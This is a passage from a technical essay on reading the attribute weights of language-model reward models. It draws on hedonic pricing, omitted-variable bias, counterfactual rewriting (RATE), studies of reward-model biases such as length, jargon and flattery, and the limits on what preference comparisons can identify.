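Weights should also be stable when the data change. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) looks for response features that annotators reward in one group of contexts and penalise in another, and keeps an effect only if it has the same sign in two separate halves of the data. Pure noise would pass this test half the time, so the effect should also be similar in size in both halves. Stable predictions don't guarantee stable weights. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted population directions to two separate halves of the Community Alignment users,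 the resulting scores had a correlation of 0.92, but the cosine similarity of the directions was only 0.37, where 1 means identical. An analyst who named attributes from these directions could have described almost the same reward in two different ways.

The most demanding check is to change a weight and see whether the choices change as expected from its label. Wang, Mu and colleagues did this on RPR with ten experts, matching each expert to criteria based on the prompts the router sent it. Giving the matching expert all the weight corrected more than 60% of the choices the model got wrong without that expert. But giving the weight to a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so the evidence for a label is the difference between the matching expert's results and a random expert's.

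## Checking for omitted attributes

In the house price example, leaving out floor area raised the coefficient on rooms. A short formula gives the size of this bias. Suppose the reward for a response depends on length $\ell$ and correctness $q$:

$$r = b\,\ell + c\,q.$$

An analyst without correctness scores regresses the reward on length alone. The slope of that regression is the covariance of reward and length divided by the variance of length:

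$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = \frac{b\,\mathrm{Var}(\ell) + c\,\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)} = b + c\,d, \qquad d = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(q,\ell)}{\mathrm{Var}(\ell)}.$$

Here $d$ is the slope of correctness on length, which is the average change in correctness, in steps, per extra unit of length. In a regression on pairs, $\ell$, $q$ and $r$ are differences between the two responses.

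Suppose length is measured in hundreds of words, with $b = 0$, $c = 2$ and $d = 0.5$. Length then has no value in itself, each step of correctness adds 2 to the score, and a response with a hundred more words is on average half a step more correct. The coefficient on length is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. This correctly predicts that longer responses in this dataset score 1 higher per hundred words, but it overstates the value of length itself, because a hundred words of padding would add nothing. If $b$ were $-1$, the coefficient would be zero, and the bias would hide a real penalty for padding.

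Measuring one omitted attribute doesn't always help if others are still omitted. Suppose $b = 0$ again, but longer responses are also more repetitive, by half a step per hundred words, and each step of repetition lowers the reward by 2. The biases from omitting correctness and repetition cancel, so the coefficient on length is correct by luck. If the analyst now adds correctness scores, and repetition and correctness are otherwise unrelated, the coefficient moves from 0 to −1.

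An analyst who can't measure an omitted attribute can still calculate how strong it would have to be to account for the length coefficient. If that coefficient is 1, $c \times d$ must equal 1, so an attribute worth 2 per unit would have to rise by half a unit per hundred words. Scoring a few dozen responses by hand is often enough to tell whether that is plausible.

### Uncorrelated attributes in a logistic regression

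In a linear regression, omitting an attribute that is uncorrelated with the others does not bias their coefficients, because $d$ is zero, but in a logistic regression on choices, it still shrinks them.

Suppose a hundred extra words really do add 1 to the reward and a step of correctness adds 2. Response A is always a hundred words longer than response B. In half the pairs A is one step more correct, and in the other half B is, so length and correctness are unrelated. Annotators choose A with probability

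$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(1+2) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(1-2) = \tfrac12(0.953 + 0.269) = 0.611.$$

The log-odds of 0.611 are 0.45, so length appears to be worth 0.45 instead of 1. Differences in correctness decide many of the choices, and an analyst who can't see correctness has to treat those choices as noise.

If the omitted part of the reward difference is independent of the measured attributes and normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, every coefficient shrinks by roughly the same factor, $1/\sqrt{1 + \pi s^2/8}$. For $s = 2$ the factor is 0.62. The ratios between coefficients, and therefore the exchange rates, are roughly unchanged.

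Shrinkage undermines the common check of adding a control and seeing whether the coefficient of interest changes. Adding correctness could raise the length coefficient from 0.62 to 1 even if the two attributes are unrelated. If they are positively correlated, adding correctness removes both the bias, which lowers the coefficient, and the shrinkage, which raises it, so the coefficient might hardly change. An analyst who has a reward model's scores can avoid the shrinkage by running a linear regression on score differences.

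### Simulated housing markets

Economists have tested what omitted attributes do to hedonic estimates by simulating markets in which they know every buyer's true valuations. Cropper, Deck and McConnell (1988), in *On the Choice of Functional Form for Hedonic Price Functions*, took houses sold in Baltimore in 1977–78 and gave invented utility functions to 200 buyers based on a local survey. Each house went to the highest bidder. Cropper and colleagues then fitted six kinds of price function to the sale prices and compared the estimated implicit prices with the buyers' marginal valuations.

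Two of the six used a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces an attribute $x$ with $(x^\lambda - 1)/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is estimated from the data. The transformation is a straight line if $\lambda = 1$ and approaches a logarithm as $\lambda$ approaches 0. The *linear Box-Cox* function adds the transformed attributes to predict a transformed price, so it is additive on the transformed price scale. The *quadratic Box-Cox* function also includes squares and products, which allow for interactions.

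The flexible forms did best when every attribute was observed. In one typical scenario, the average error was 13% of the true valuation for the quadratic Box-Cox function, 14% for the linear Box-Cox function, and 48% for a plain linear function. The ranking changed when Cropper and colleagues removed attributes or replaced them with proxies. When the number of rooms replaced floor area, both quadratic functions underestimated the value of one minor attribute, the share of households with children, by about 600%. The average spread of errors rose from 0.6 to 4.7 times the true valuation for the quadratic Box-Cox function, but only from 0.33 to 0.47 times for the linear Box-Cox function. Across ten scenarios with missing or replaced attributes, simple forms generally did better than quadratic ones.

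Their explanation is that an implicit price in a quadratic function depends on many coefficients. An omitted attribute biases all of them, and there is no reason for the biases to cancel. The sample of 200 houses was also small for such a model, since a quadratic function of twelve attributes has close to 90 coefficients.

For two decades economists cited this result to justify simple price functions. Kuminoff, Parmeter and Pope (2010), in *Which Hedonic Models Can We Trust*, repeated the exercise with larger samples and newer methods. They calibrated simulated buyers to about 104,000 sales in Wake County, North Carolina, and drew markets of 2,000 homes with eleven attributes. They then omitted three neighbourhood features: median income, the share of residents under 18, and the distance to a shopping centre. The table shows the average error in the implicit prices, as a percentage of buyers'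 true valuations.

| | Linear | Linear Box-Cox | Quadratic | Quadratic Box-Cox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attributes observed | 40% | 35% | 26% | 13% |
| Three attributes missing | 81% | 76% | 64% | 71% |
| Three missing, with a constant for each census tract | 43% | 41% | 28% | 26% |

The missing attributes did the most damage to the quadratic Box-Cox function, as in the 1988 study. But with ten times as many houses, that function was still no worse than the simpler forms. Giving each census tract its own constant (a *fixed effect*) removed most of the damage. The regression then compares only houses in the same tract, which have similar neighbours and access to shops.

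Kuminoff and colleagues also simulated a quasi-experiment, in which a new highway shortened commutes in some tracts. A difference-in-differences regression compares price changes between places with larger and smaller reductions in commuting time. Averaged over all their simulations with omitted attributes, the regression's error for neighbourhood attributes was 12 percentage points lower than that of a single cross-section. But when they hid the same three attributes and used simple price functions, its error for commuting time was 33–43%, compared with 17–23% for a cross-section with tract constants. Two of the hidden attributes had changed at the same time as the commutes, so the regression mixed their effects with the highway's.

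Comparing responses to the same prompt is like comparing houses in the same tract. It controls for everything the responses share, such as the topic and difficulty of the question, but not for correctness, which differs between them. Arena's style control doesn't control for correctness either.

### Interaction or omitted attribute?

Omitting an attribute can make the remaining attributes appear to interact. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Long answers with examples are correct 70% of the time, and answers with any other combination of length and examples are correct 20% of the time. An analyst without correctness scores finds an average reward of 1.4 for long answers with examples and 0.4 for each of the other three combinations. The interaction is 1.4 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.4 = 1, so examples seem to help only in long answers, although the reward depends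 only on correctness.

In a logistic regression, omitting an attribute can change the estimated weights of the others even if it is uncorrelated with them. Suppose correctness is omitted, and it varies a lot between answers to maths questions but hardly at all in small talk. A length effect of 1 in both settings could then be estimated as 0.45 for maths and 1 for small talk, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that the weight on length depends on the prompt.

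Conversely, an interaction can be mistaken for an omitted attribute. In the earlier example, a confident tone adds 1 for a correct answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. If confidence and correctness are unrelated, the coefficient on confidence is 0.6 in a dataset where 80% of answers are correct and −0.4 in one where 30% are. The interaction causes this change of sign, but an analyst might attribute it to an unmeasured quality that is positively correlated with confidence in the first dataset and negatively correlated with it in the second.

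Correctness scores would resolve all these cases. If the regression included correctness, the interaction between length and examples would disappear, but the effect of confidence would still need a product term. Without the scores, the analyst has to change the text while keeping correctness fixed.

### Rewriting responses twice

A counterfactual rewrite is a copy of a response in which one attribute has changed and the rest is as close to the original as possible. If a longer copy of an answer makes the same claims with the same accuracy, its extra reward can't be due to correctness. Language models can produce such copies cheaply, but they tend to change other things too. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, proposed a way to correct for this:

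1. Label each response according to whether it has the attribute, such as positive sentiment.
2. Have a language model rewrite the response to reverse the attribute and change nothing else.
3. Have it rewrite the result to reverse the attribute again.
4. Score both rewrites with the reward model, and subtract the score of the one without the attribute from the score of the one with it.
5. Average these differences over all responses.

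The original's score doesn't enter the calculation. One of their examples shows why. They added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, and then measured how much a reward model valued beginning with a vowel, which should be worth nothing. The rewriter, GPT-4o, corrected the typos without being asked:

| Version of the review | Begins with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | yes | many | −7.6 |
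| First rewrite | no | none | −5.6 |
| Second rewrite | yes | none | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that an initial vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. Comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero, because neither has typos. Across all the reviews, RATE's estimate stayed near zero as Reber and colleagues added more typos. The error of the single-rewrite estimate grew, as did the error of the plain method, which compares the average rewards of reviews with and without the attribute.

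In a second test, they used a sentiment classifier as the reward model, since it should respond to sentiment, not length. They resampled film reviews until every positive review was long and every negative one was short. The plain comparison of averages then showed a large effect of length, as the formula $b + c\,d$ predicts, but RATE's estimate again stayed near zero.

On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' apparent preference for long answers may be mostly an artefact of comparing averages. They also looked at a reward model whose developers had tried to remove several biases, including a length bias. By RATE's estimate, the developers' changes reduced the length bias less than it had seemed, and may have led the model to penalise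 complexity.

The proof that RATE works assumes a form of additivity, so RATE is not a neutral test of additivity. The proof requires that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their contribution to the reward adds to everything else. If length increased the reward more in tidy text than in text full of typos, RATE would measure its value in tidy text. The proof allows interactions between the target attribute and properties that the rewriter leaves unchanged. An analyst can therefore average the differences separately for correct and incorrect answers, and a gap between the two averages is evidence of an interaction.

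Reber and colleagues did something similar by taking separate averages over responses that originally had the attribute and responses that didn't. If the reward were additive and the edits were equal in size, the two averages would be the same. They differed substantially for helpfulness, which suggests an interaction unless the edits that added helpfulness were larger than the ones that removed it.

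### Biases in the reward model itself

Rewriting removes the bias from the analyst's estimate, but the reward model may have learned a similar bias from its training data. If experts use more jargon and annotators prefer expert answers, a model that can't fully detect expertise will learn to reward jargon. Adding jargon to an answer without adding expertise can reveal this bias.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used RATE's rewrites to test five attributes: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user, and vagueness. It tested four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges. Each attribute had 100 pairs of rewrites, and three people judged each pair.

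The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time and the wordier version 60.1% of the time. The preference for lists was stronger but less of a problem, because people liked lists about as often, and the models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%. The implicit value of an attribute in a reward model is evidence of bias only if it differs from the value people place on that attribute.

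The commercial judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The reward models chose it slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs. A model can reward an attribute at the right average rate but on the wrong pairs. An additive summary would miss this if flattery interacts with something else. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since three people per pair are too few to settle close calls.

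Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of the problem to the training data that all four reward models shared. When only one response in a pair had a list, that response was preferred 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. On the rewritten pairs, the correlation between the five attributes and the choices averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people.

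These results measure how often the models chose a version, not the size of the score difference, so they don't give implicit prices. They also don't settle how large length bias is. A 60% preference for wordier versions is compatible with Reber and colleagues' finding that the effect is smaller than it looks, and some reward models favor shorter versions. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) lengthened good answers and then shortened them again in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*. Their ordinary reward model scored the longer version higher only 24.6% of the time.

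### Training reward models on edited text

Edited responses can also serve as training data. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs in which neither response had a given bias, rewrote the rejected response to add it, and trained the reward models to prefer the other response. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but by only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models now penalised attributes that they hadn't overvalued before. This is unsurprising, since the new pairs always put the added attribute in the worse response and so reversed its correlation with good answers.

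This method works only for biases the developer has thought of. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid listing biases. A language model names the attributes that *should* matter for a question, such as accuracy, and then writes versions of an answer that are better or worse on one of them. The edits also change other things, such as length. To keep the reward model from learning to score these other changes, they show it the same two answers with an unrelated question and label them a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench rose by up to 5.4%, with larger gains on safety.

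The step with the unrelated question relies on a kind of additivity. It trains the model to give no value to extra length in an irrelevant answer, in the hope that this carries over to relevant ones. If the effects of length and relevance interact, a model could fit both kinds of training pair and still reward padding in relevant answers.

Other researchers separate wanted from unwanted attributes inside the network. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits the network's internal state into two parts and gives the reward head only one. A second head is trained to predict human choices from the other part, while the network is trained to prevent this. To test the method, the researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred and 20% of rejected responses in the training data. When the phrase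 no longer indicated quality, an ordinary reward model's accuracy was 11.4 percentage points lower than after training on clean data, while the factored model's was 1.7 points lower.

It isn't clear why the method works, because the phrase did predict human choices in the training data. Nothing in the training objective distinguishes a predictive phrase from a predictive sign of quality, so the phrase could have ended up in the part that determines the reward. The method also limits how much information that part can hold, which may be why it works. Yang and colleagues also report that their model's average reward hardly changed with the length of maths solutions. But this only compares averages, and $b + c\,d$ can be near zero when $b$ is not.

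Lu and colleagues explicitly assume that a response's internal representation is the sum of one term for the prompt's intent and another for everything unrelated to it, such as padding and flattery. They also assume that the unrelated part is independent of the prompt, which fails when a user asks for a short answer. A small network is trained to reconstruct the prompt from the response, and the reconstruction error is used in training the reward model. For the larger of two models, overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8%. In the length test, that model scored the longer version higher 48.0% of the time, up from 24.6% and close to an even split.

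On safety, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 88.2% for the larger model and from 83.2% to 79.1% for the smaller one. Lu and colleagues explain that a good answer to a harmful request departs from what the user intended. The value of following the user's intent therefore depends on how harmful the request is, and giving it the same bonus for every prompt will be wrong for some prompts. They had already switched the bonus off for about the most extreme 7% of training pairs.

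### What rewriting can't fix

Rewriting twice cancels side effects that occur in both directions, like corrected typos, but not changes that come and go with the target attribute. One answer in Reber and colleagues' data listed what a degree in criminal justice prepares people to do. Asked to make the sentiment negative, GPT-4o wrote that the degree was *unable* to prepare people to do these things, and the reward fell from 0.107 to 0.039. The second rewrite restored the claim, and the reward rose to 0.109. RATE therefore counts the whole 0.070 difference between the two rewrites as the value of positive sentiment, although the first rewrite also made a true statement false.

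In another example, the rewriter made a request for clarification more positive by replacing it with an answer. Some texts don't have the attribute. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it eventually produced a version about clothes that are "annoyingly the same size". Reber and colleagues recommend reading samples of the rewrites, adjusting the instructions, and avoiding datasets where the attribute isn't well defined.

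Some attributes can't be changed on their own. A longer answer, for example, must add something, such as repetition, detail or caveats, and a reward model may score each of these differently. "Make this longer" and "make this longer by repeating yourself" therefore define different attributes, which may have different values. An analyst who reports a value for length should also report the instruction used to produce the longer text.

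Rewriting also can't measure an attribute nobody has thought to name, and such an attribute can matter much more once a policy trains against the reward. RATE offers a partial check. The original response and its second rewrite have the same value of the target attribute, so any consistent difference between their rewards must come from something else. In the vowel example, the reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6, which would have alerted an analyst who didn't know about the typos. Reading the responses with the largest differences may reveal the missing attribute, provided the rewriter changes it.

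## What comparisons cannot determine

Even if an analyst scores every attribute that affects the reward and collects unlimited comparisons, some attribute values may be impossible to recover, because different rewards can lead to exactly the same choices. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe this with a function $f$ that maps a reward to the data it would produce with unlimited sampling. If $f(r_1) = f(r_2)$, no amount of that kind of data can distinguish $r_1$ from $r_2$. Two such rewards can put different values on the same attribute. This often doesn't matter, because a developer who only wants to train a policy can use either reward if both lead to the same policy.

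### Attributes of the prompt

As the first section noted, adding the same constant to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change any choice probability. An attribute of the prompt alone adds such a constant. Suppose the reward contains a term $v \cdot d(x)$, where $d(x)$ is the difficulty of the question. Both responses answer the same question, so the term cancels and every value of $v$, not just zero, fits the comparisons equally well. If difficulty multiplies an attribute of the response, as in $v \cdot d(x)\,a(x,y)$, the term doesn't cancel. Comparisons can therefore show that explanations add more reward on hard questions, but not whether hard questions themselves receive higher rewards.

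A trained reward model still outputs a number for every prompt, so an analyst who regresses raw scores on attributes across prompts will get a coefficient for difficulty. But that coefficient reflects accidents of training. Giving each prompt its own constant in the regression avoids this.

The undetermined constants also cause trouble when developers combine reward models. If one model scores responses A and B at 5 and 4, a second scores them at 0 and 2, and the developer uses the lower score for each response, B wins by 2 to 0. Adding 10 to both of the second model's scores leaves its preferences unchanged, but A then wins by 5 to 4. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) adds a small penalty on $(r(x,y_c) + r(x,y_r))^2$ during training, which pulls each pair's scores towards an average of zero. The penalty makes the models comparable by convention and adds no information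 about prompts. Reward models trained on ratings of single responses don't have this problem.

When comparisons fall into unconnected groups, they also cannot determine how items in different groups compare. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives the example of a dataset that compares poems only with poems and code only with code. Such a dataset provides no basis for comparing a poem with a piece of code.

### The scale of the reward

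The Bradley–Terry model follows from assuming that annotators perceive each reward with a random error and choose the response that seems better. If the size of the error is $s$, then

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r(x,A) - r(x,B)}{s}\right).$$

Doubling both the rewards and $s$, the size of annotator error, doesn't change the predicted choices. The usual formula sets $s = 1$, so a length coefficient of 0.49 means 0.49 units of annotator error. Suppose every coefficient is half as large for maths questions as for small talk. Annotators may care half as much about everything, or their errors may be twice as large, and the comparisons fit both explanations. If only the length coefficient is smaller, a difference in noise can't explain it.

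Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, let the error differ between responses and prove that comparisons still do not determine the overall scale. They then show that two absolute judgements per response are enough to fix it. Suppose 84% of annotators say a response reaches a quality of 1 and 16% say it reaches 3. On a normal curve, these thresholds lie one standard deviation below and above the mean, so the reward is 2 and the error's standard deviation is 1. If the same thresholds apply to all prompts, they also fix the prompt constants. But preference datasets rarely include such judgements, so Fang and colleagues derived them from another reward model's scores or an AI judge's ratings, which then determine the scale.

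Annotators' errors may also be systematic. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers annotators who attend only partly to what matters and otherwise follow habits, such as favouring familiar formats. Without further restrictions, comparisons can't separate the reward from attention and habit. If an annotator habitually favours concise answers, a Bradley–Terry model can fit the choices perfectly and still include the habit in the value of brevity.

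Comparisons can at least show that no reward fits. Suppose annotators prefer A to B and B to C, each with log-odds of 1. Under a Bradley–Terry model, they must then prefer A to C with log-odds of 2, or 88% of the time. If the true figure is 60%, no Bradley–Terry reward can reproduce all three preference rates, whatever attributes the analyst uses.

### Attributes that always move together

Suppose every example in a set of responses takes exactly 50 words, and nothing else affects length. These three sets of coefficients then make identical predictions for every pair:

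| Value per example | Value per hundred words | One more example, with its 50 words | A hundred words of padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | −2 |

The comparison data determine the combined reward for an example and the words it adds, but not how much of that reward comes from each. This matters once a policy learns to pad its answers, because padding adds words without adding examples.

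In general, write $\Delta a$ for the list of attribute differences between two responses. If some combination $v$ of attributes never differs within a pair, so that $v \cdot \Delta a = 0$ throughout the data, then

$$(w + t v)\cdot \Delta a = w \cdot \Delta a$$

for any number $t$, and all the coefficient vectors $w + tv$ fit equally well. In the table, $v = (1, -2)$. An analyst can therefore predict the reward difference for a new pair only if its attribute differences are a weighted sum of differences already in the data.

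Analysts sometimes create this problem through their choice of attributes. The logarithm of the word count is the logarithm of the number of sentences plus the logarithm of the words per sentence, so a regression that includes all three has no unique solution. Having too few responses causes the same problem. Eleven responses to one prompt give at most ten independent differences, so ten attributes need at least eleven responses if the weights are specific to that prompt. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) uses the same count to show that observing a player's choices among $d$ or fewer actions can't reveal a reward that is linear in $d$ attributes.

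Software often penalises large coefficients, which makes the answer unique but hides the problem. In the example, a very small penalty on squared coefficients gives 0.8 per example and 0.4 per hundred words. If the analyst measures length in single words instead, the same penalty gives almost nothing per example and 2 per hundred words. The value assigned to examples therefore depends on the unit used for length. With nearly collinear attributes, such as helpfulness and correctness in HelpSteer2, the data do favour one division, but only weakly.

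### The choice of coordinates

A reward head computes $w \cdot h$ from the internal state $h$, plus a constant. For any invertible matrix $M$, one can describe the same state by new coordinates $h' = Mh$ and use the weights $w' = (M^{-1})^\top w$. The reward is unchanged:

$$w' \cdot h' = w^\top M^{-1} M h = w \cdot h.$$

For example, let $r = 3h_1 + h_2$. With the coordinates $h_1$ and $u = h_1 + h_2$, the same reward is $2h_1 + u$. Although $h_1$ is unchanged, its weight falls from 3 to 2 because the coordinate held fixed is now $u$ instead of $h_2$. When $h_1$ rises by 1, $h_2$ must fall by 1 to keep $u$ fixed. An analyst could even choose the reward as one of the coordinates, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on everything else.

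So ranking a network's internal coordinates by weight means nothing unless there is a reason to prefer those coordinates. For houses, the reason is that a surveyor can measure floor area and count rooms separately, but for a network someone has to supply a reason.

Cosine similarity between two reward directions depends on the coordinates too. It counts weights along directions in which the internal states hardly vary, even though those weights barely affect scores. This can explain why the two directions that Eldagla and colleagues fitted to separate halves of the Community Alignment users gave similar scores despite their low cosine similarity.

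### Outside the range of the data

In the worked example on fitting, each hundred words added 0.49 to the reward, and the responses were between 200 and 500 words long. The table compares that linear reward with a logarithmic one that has the same total gain from 200 to 500 words, and with one that is linear up to 500 words and then flat. The percentages are the chances that annotators prefer the longer response.

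| Comparison | Linear | Logarithmic | Linear, then flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 words against 200 | 62% | 66% | 62% |
| 500 words against 200 | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| 2,000 words against 500 | 99.9% | 90% | 50% |

An analyst could rule out the logarithm with enough comparisons of 300-word responses, but no number of comparisons of responses up to 500 words can distinguish the first column from the last. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes the same point about preference learning in general, which identifies reward differences only for responses that the comparisons cover.

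Where comparisons don't determine a neural reward model's scores, its pretraining can influence them. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used ten reward models to score single words as answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Relative to each other, models built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, like "love", and models built on Meta's Llama favoured words about achievement and independence. The difference appeared even between models trained on the same preference data, and Christian and colleagues traced it to the language models they were built on. Preference datasets consist mostly of full responses, so they provide little evidence about how to rank "love" and "freedom". The value that such a reward model assigns to freedom would therefore largely reflect its pretraining.

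### Marginal prices from a single market

Economists ran into a related problem when they tried to get from prices to demand. Sherwin Rosen's 1974 paper suggested estimating the price function first, computing the marginal price that each buyer paid, and then regressing those marginal prices on the attributes and on buyers' characteristics. Brown and Rosen (1982), in *On the Estimation of Structural Hedonic Price Models*, warned that this could fail. (Their Rosen is Harvey Rosen.)

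Brown (1983), in *Structural Estimation in Implicit Markets*, gives the algebra. Suppose the price of a house depends on air quality $z$ as $p(z) = g_0 z + \tfrac12 g_1 z^2$, so the marginal price is $g_0 + g_1 z$. The economist wants to know buyers' marginal valuation, $a_0 + a_1 z + a_2 y$, where $y$ is income. Regressing the computed marginal price on $z$ and $y$ gives

$$a_0 = g_0, \qquad a_1 = g_1, \qquad a_2 = 0,$$

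with a perfect fit. Income seems not to matter, and the "demand curve" is just the slope of the price function again. The economist calculated the marginal prices from $z$, so they contain no information that $z$ didn't.

When a regression partly reproduces the definition of its outcome variable, the problem is easy to miss unless the fit is perfect. In a 1978 study of clean air, David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld defined the logarithm of willingness to pay as a constant plus the logarithms of pollution and median house value. They then regressed it on the logarithms of pollution and income, and found coefficients of 0.87 for pollution and 1.00 for income. House values and incomes had a correlation of 0.82 in their data. Brown suspected that income was acting as a proxy for house values and that the regression had mostly reproduced the definition.

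Data from several cities can solve the problem if price functions differ between cities while tastes don't. Curvature can also help, for example if the marginal price is quadratic in air quality and demand is linear. But Brown pointed out that data from one city can't test whether demand is linear, and many economists came to see identification by curvature as arbitrary.

Ekeland, Heckman and Nesheim (2003), in *Identification and Estimation of Hedonic Models*, replied that the curvature comes from the economics. With a single attribute and utility linear in money, the curvature of the price function is a weighted average of the curvatures of buyers' preferences and sellers' technology, so it usually differs from both. The marginal price is a straight line in a special case with quadratic preferences and costs and normally distributed differences between people and between firms. When Ekeland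 and colleagues replaced each normal distribution with a mixture of two, giving the second only 10% of the weight, the marginal price became curved. They prove that one market is then almost always enough to identify preferences, up to a choice of origin and unit.

That answers the objection about arbitrariness, but the proof assumes that the attribute, the buyer's observed traits and the buyer's unobserved tastes enter the marginal valuation additively, possibly after a known transformation. It also assumes that the unobserved tastes are unrelated to the observed traits. Because the proof relies on additivity to identify preferences, the result isn't evidence for additivity. The curvature may also be too slight to be useful in a real sample.

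The same circularity can arise with reward models. If an analyst fits a logarithmic curve for length, computes its slope at each response and plots the slopes against length, the plot will show diminishing returns whether or not the reward model has them.

### Rewards earned over several steps

An agent that browses the web or writes software may earn rewards at many steps. Let $s$ be the state of its task, $a$ its action, $s'$ the next state, and $\gamma$ a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Potential-based shaping* picks any function $\Phi$ of the state and changes the reward to

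$$r'(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole task, the added terms cancel except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T \Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi$ is zero at the end of the task, every course of action from the same starting state loses the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best course stays the best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policies.

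Suppose a coding agent gets 10 points if its program passes the tests, and there is no discounting. Let $\Phi$ be 0 at the start, 4 after planning, 7 after drafting, and 0 at the end.

| | Plan | Draft | Finish | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward, tests pass | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Shaped reward, tests pass | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Original reward, tests fail | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shaped reward, tests fail | 4 | 3 | −7 | 0 |

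An analyst would conclude from the shaped reward that planning is worth 4 points, but in the original reward it is worth nothing in itself, and both rewards lead to the same behaviour. The prompt constant is the simplest case of shaping, with a single step. The problem also affects rewards for single tokens. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, describe writing as a task in which the state is the text so far and each action is the next token. Comparisons of whole responses can't show which tokens earned the reward.

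Behaviour leaves the same gap. Suppose an agent chooses each action with probability proportional to $\exp(Q(s,a))$, where $Q$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value $V$ of the next state. Then $\log \pi(a \mid s) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \log \pi(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big].$$

The policy determines the first term, and every choice of $V$ gives a reward that explains the policy. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) credits the theorem to the economists Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar in 2002 and to Cao and colleagues in 2021. Adding a rule that selects one $V$, as in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025), makes the answer unique but doesn't make the selected reward more likely to be the true one.

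Skalse and colleagues worked out what different kinds of data leave open, assuming unlimited data and a known environment:

| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Action probabilities of the kind above | Shaping, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Noisy comparisons of complete courses of action | Shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and rewards for steps the agent can never reach |
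| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only rewards for impossible steps |
| Error-free rankings of fragments | The scale and rewards for impossible steps, and in some environments much more |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than error-free ones because the frequency of mistakes shows how large a difference is, but only if the analyst knows the exact form of the noise. Comparing fragments is so informative because it includes comparing a single step with nothing. For the coding agent, people would have to judge a plan that accomplishes nothing.

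Moving reward between an action's outcomes without changing their average is harmless until the environment changes. If an action succeeds half the time, rewards of 1 for success and 1 for failure have the same average as rewards of 2 and 0. If the action later succeeds 90% of the time, the averages become 1 and 1.8. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the outcome probabilities change, a reward that fitted perfectly before can have any average value. This problem arises only if the reward depends on the outcome as well as the action, and the outcome is uncertain. Once a model has picked a token, the next state of the text is certain, but a website's or customer's response is not.

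### Which statements survive

Instead of trying to recover the one true reward, a researcher can look for conclusions that hold for every reward that fits. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes this approach: it first characterises the rewards that would produce the same comparisons, and then examines which guarantees remain. For typical statements about attribute values, the results would be:

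| Statement | Does it hold for every reward that fits? |
|---|---|
| "A scores higher than B on this prompt" | Yes, if the comparisons connect A and B |
| "One step of correctness is worth 200 words" | Yes, if the reward is linear in that range and the two attributes varied separately |
| "A hundred words are worth 0.49" | Only after fixing the size of the noise |
| "Medical answers earn more than maths answers" | No |
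| "The 1,207th coordinate has the largest weight" | No |
| "Planning is worth 4 points" | No |

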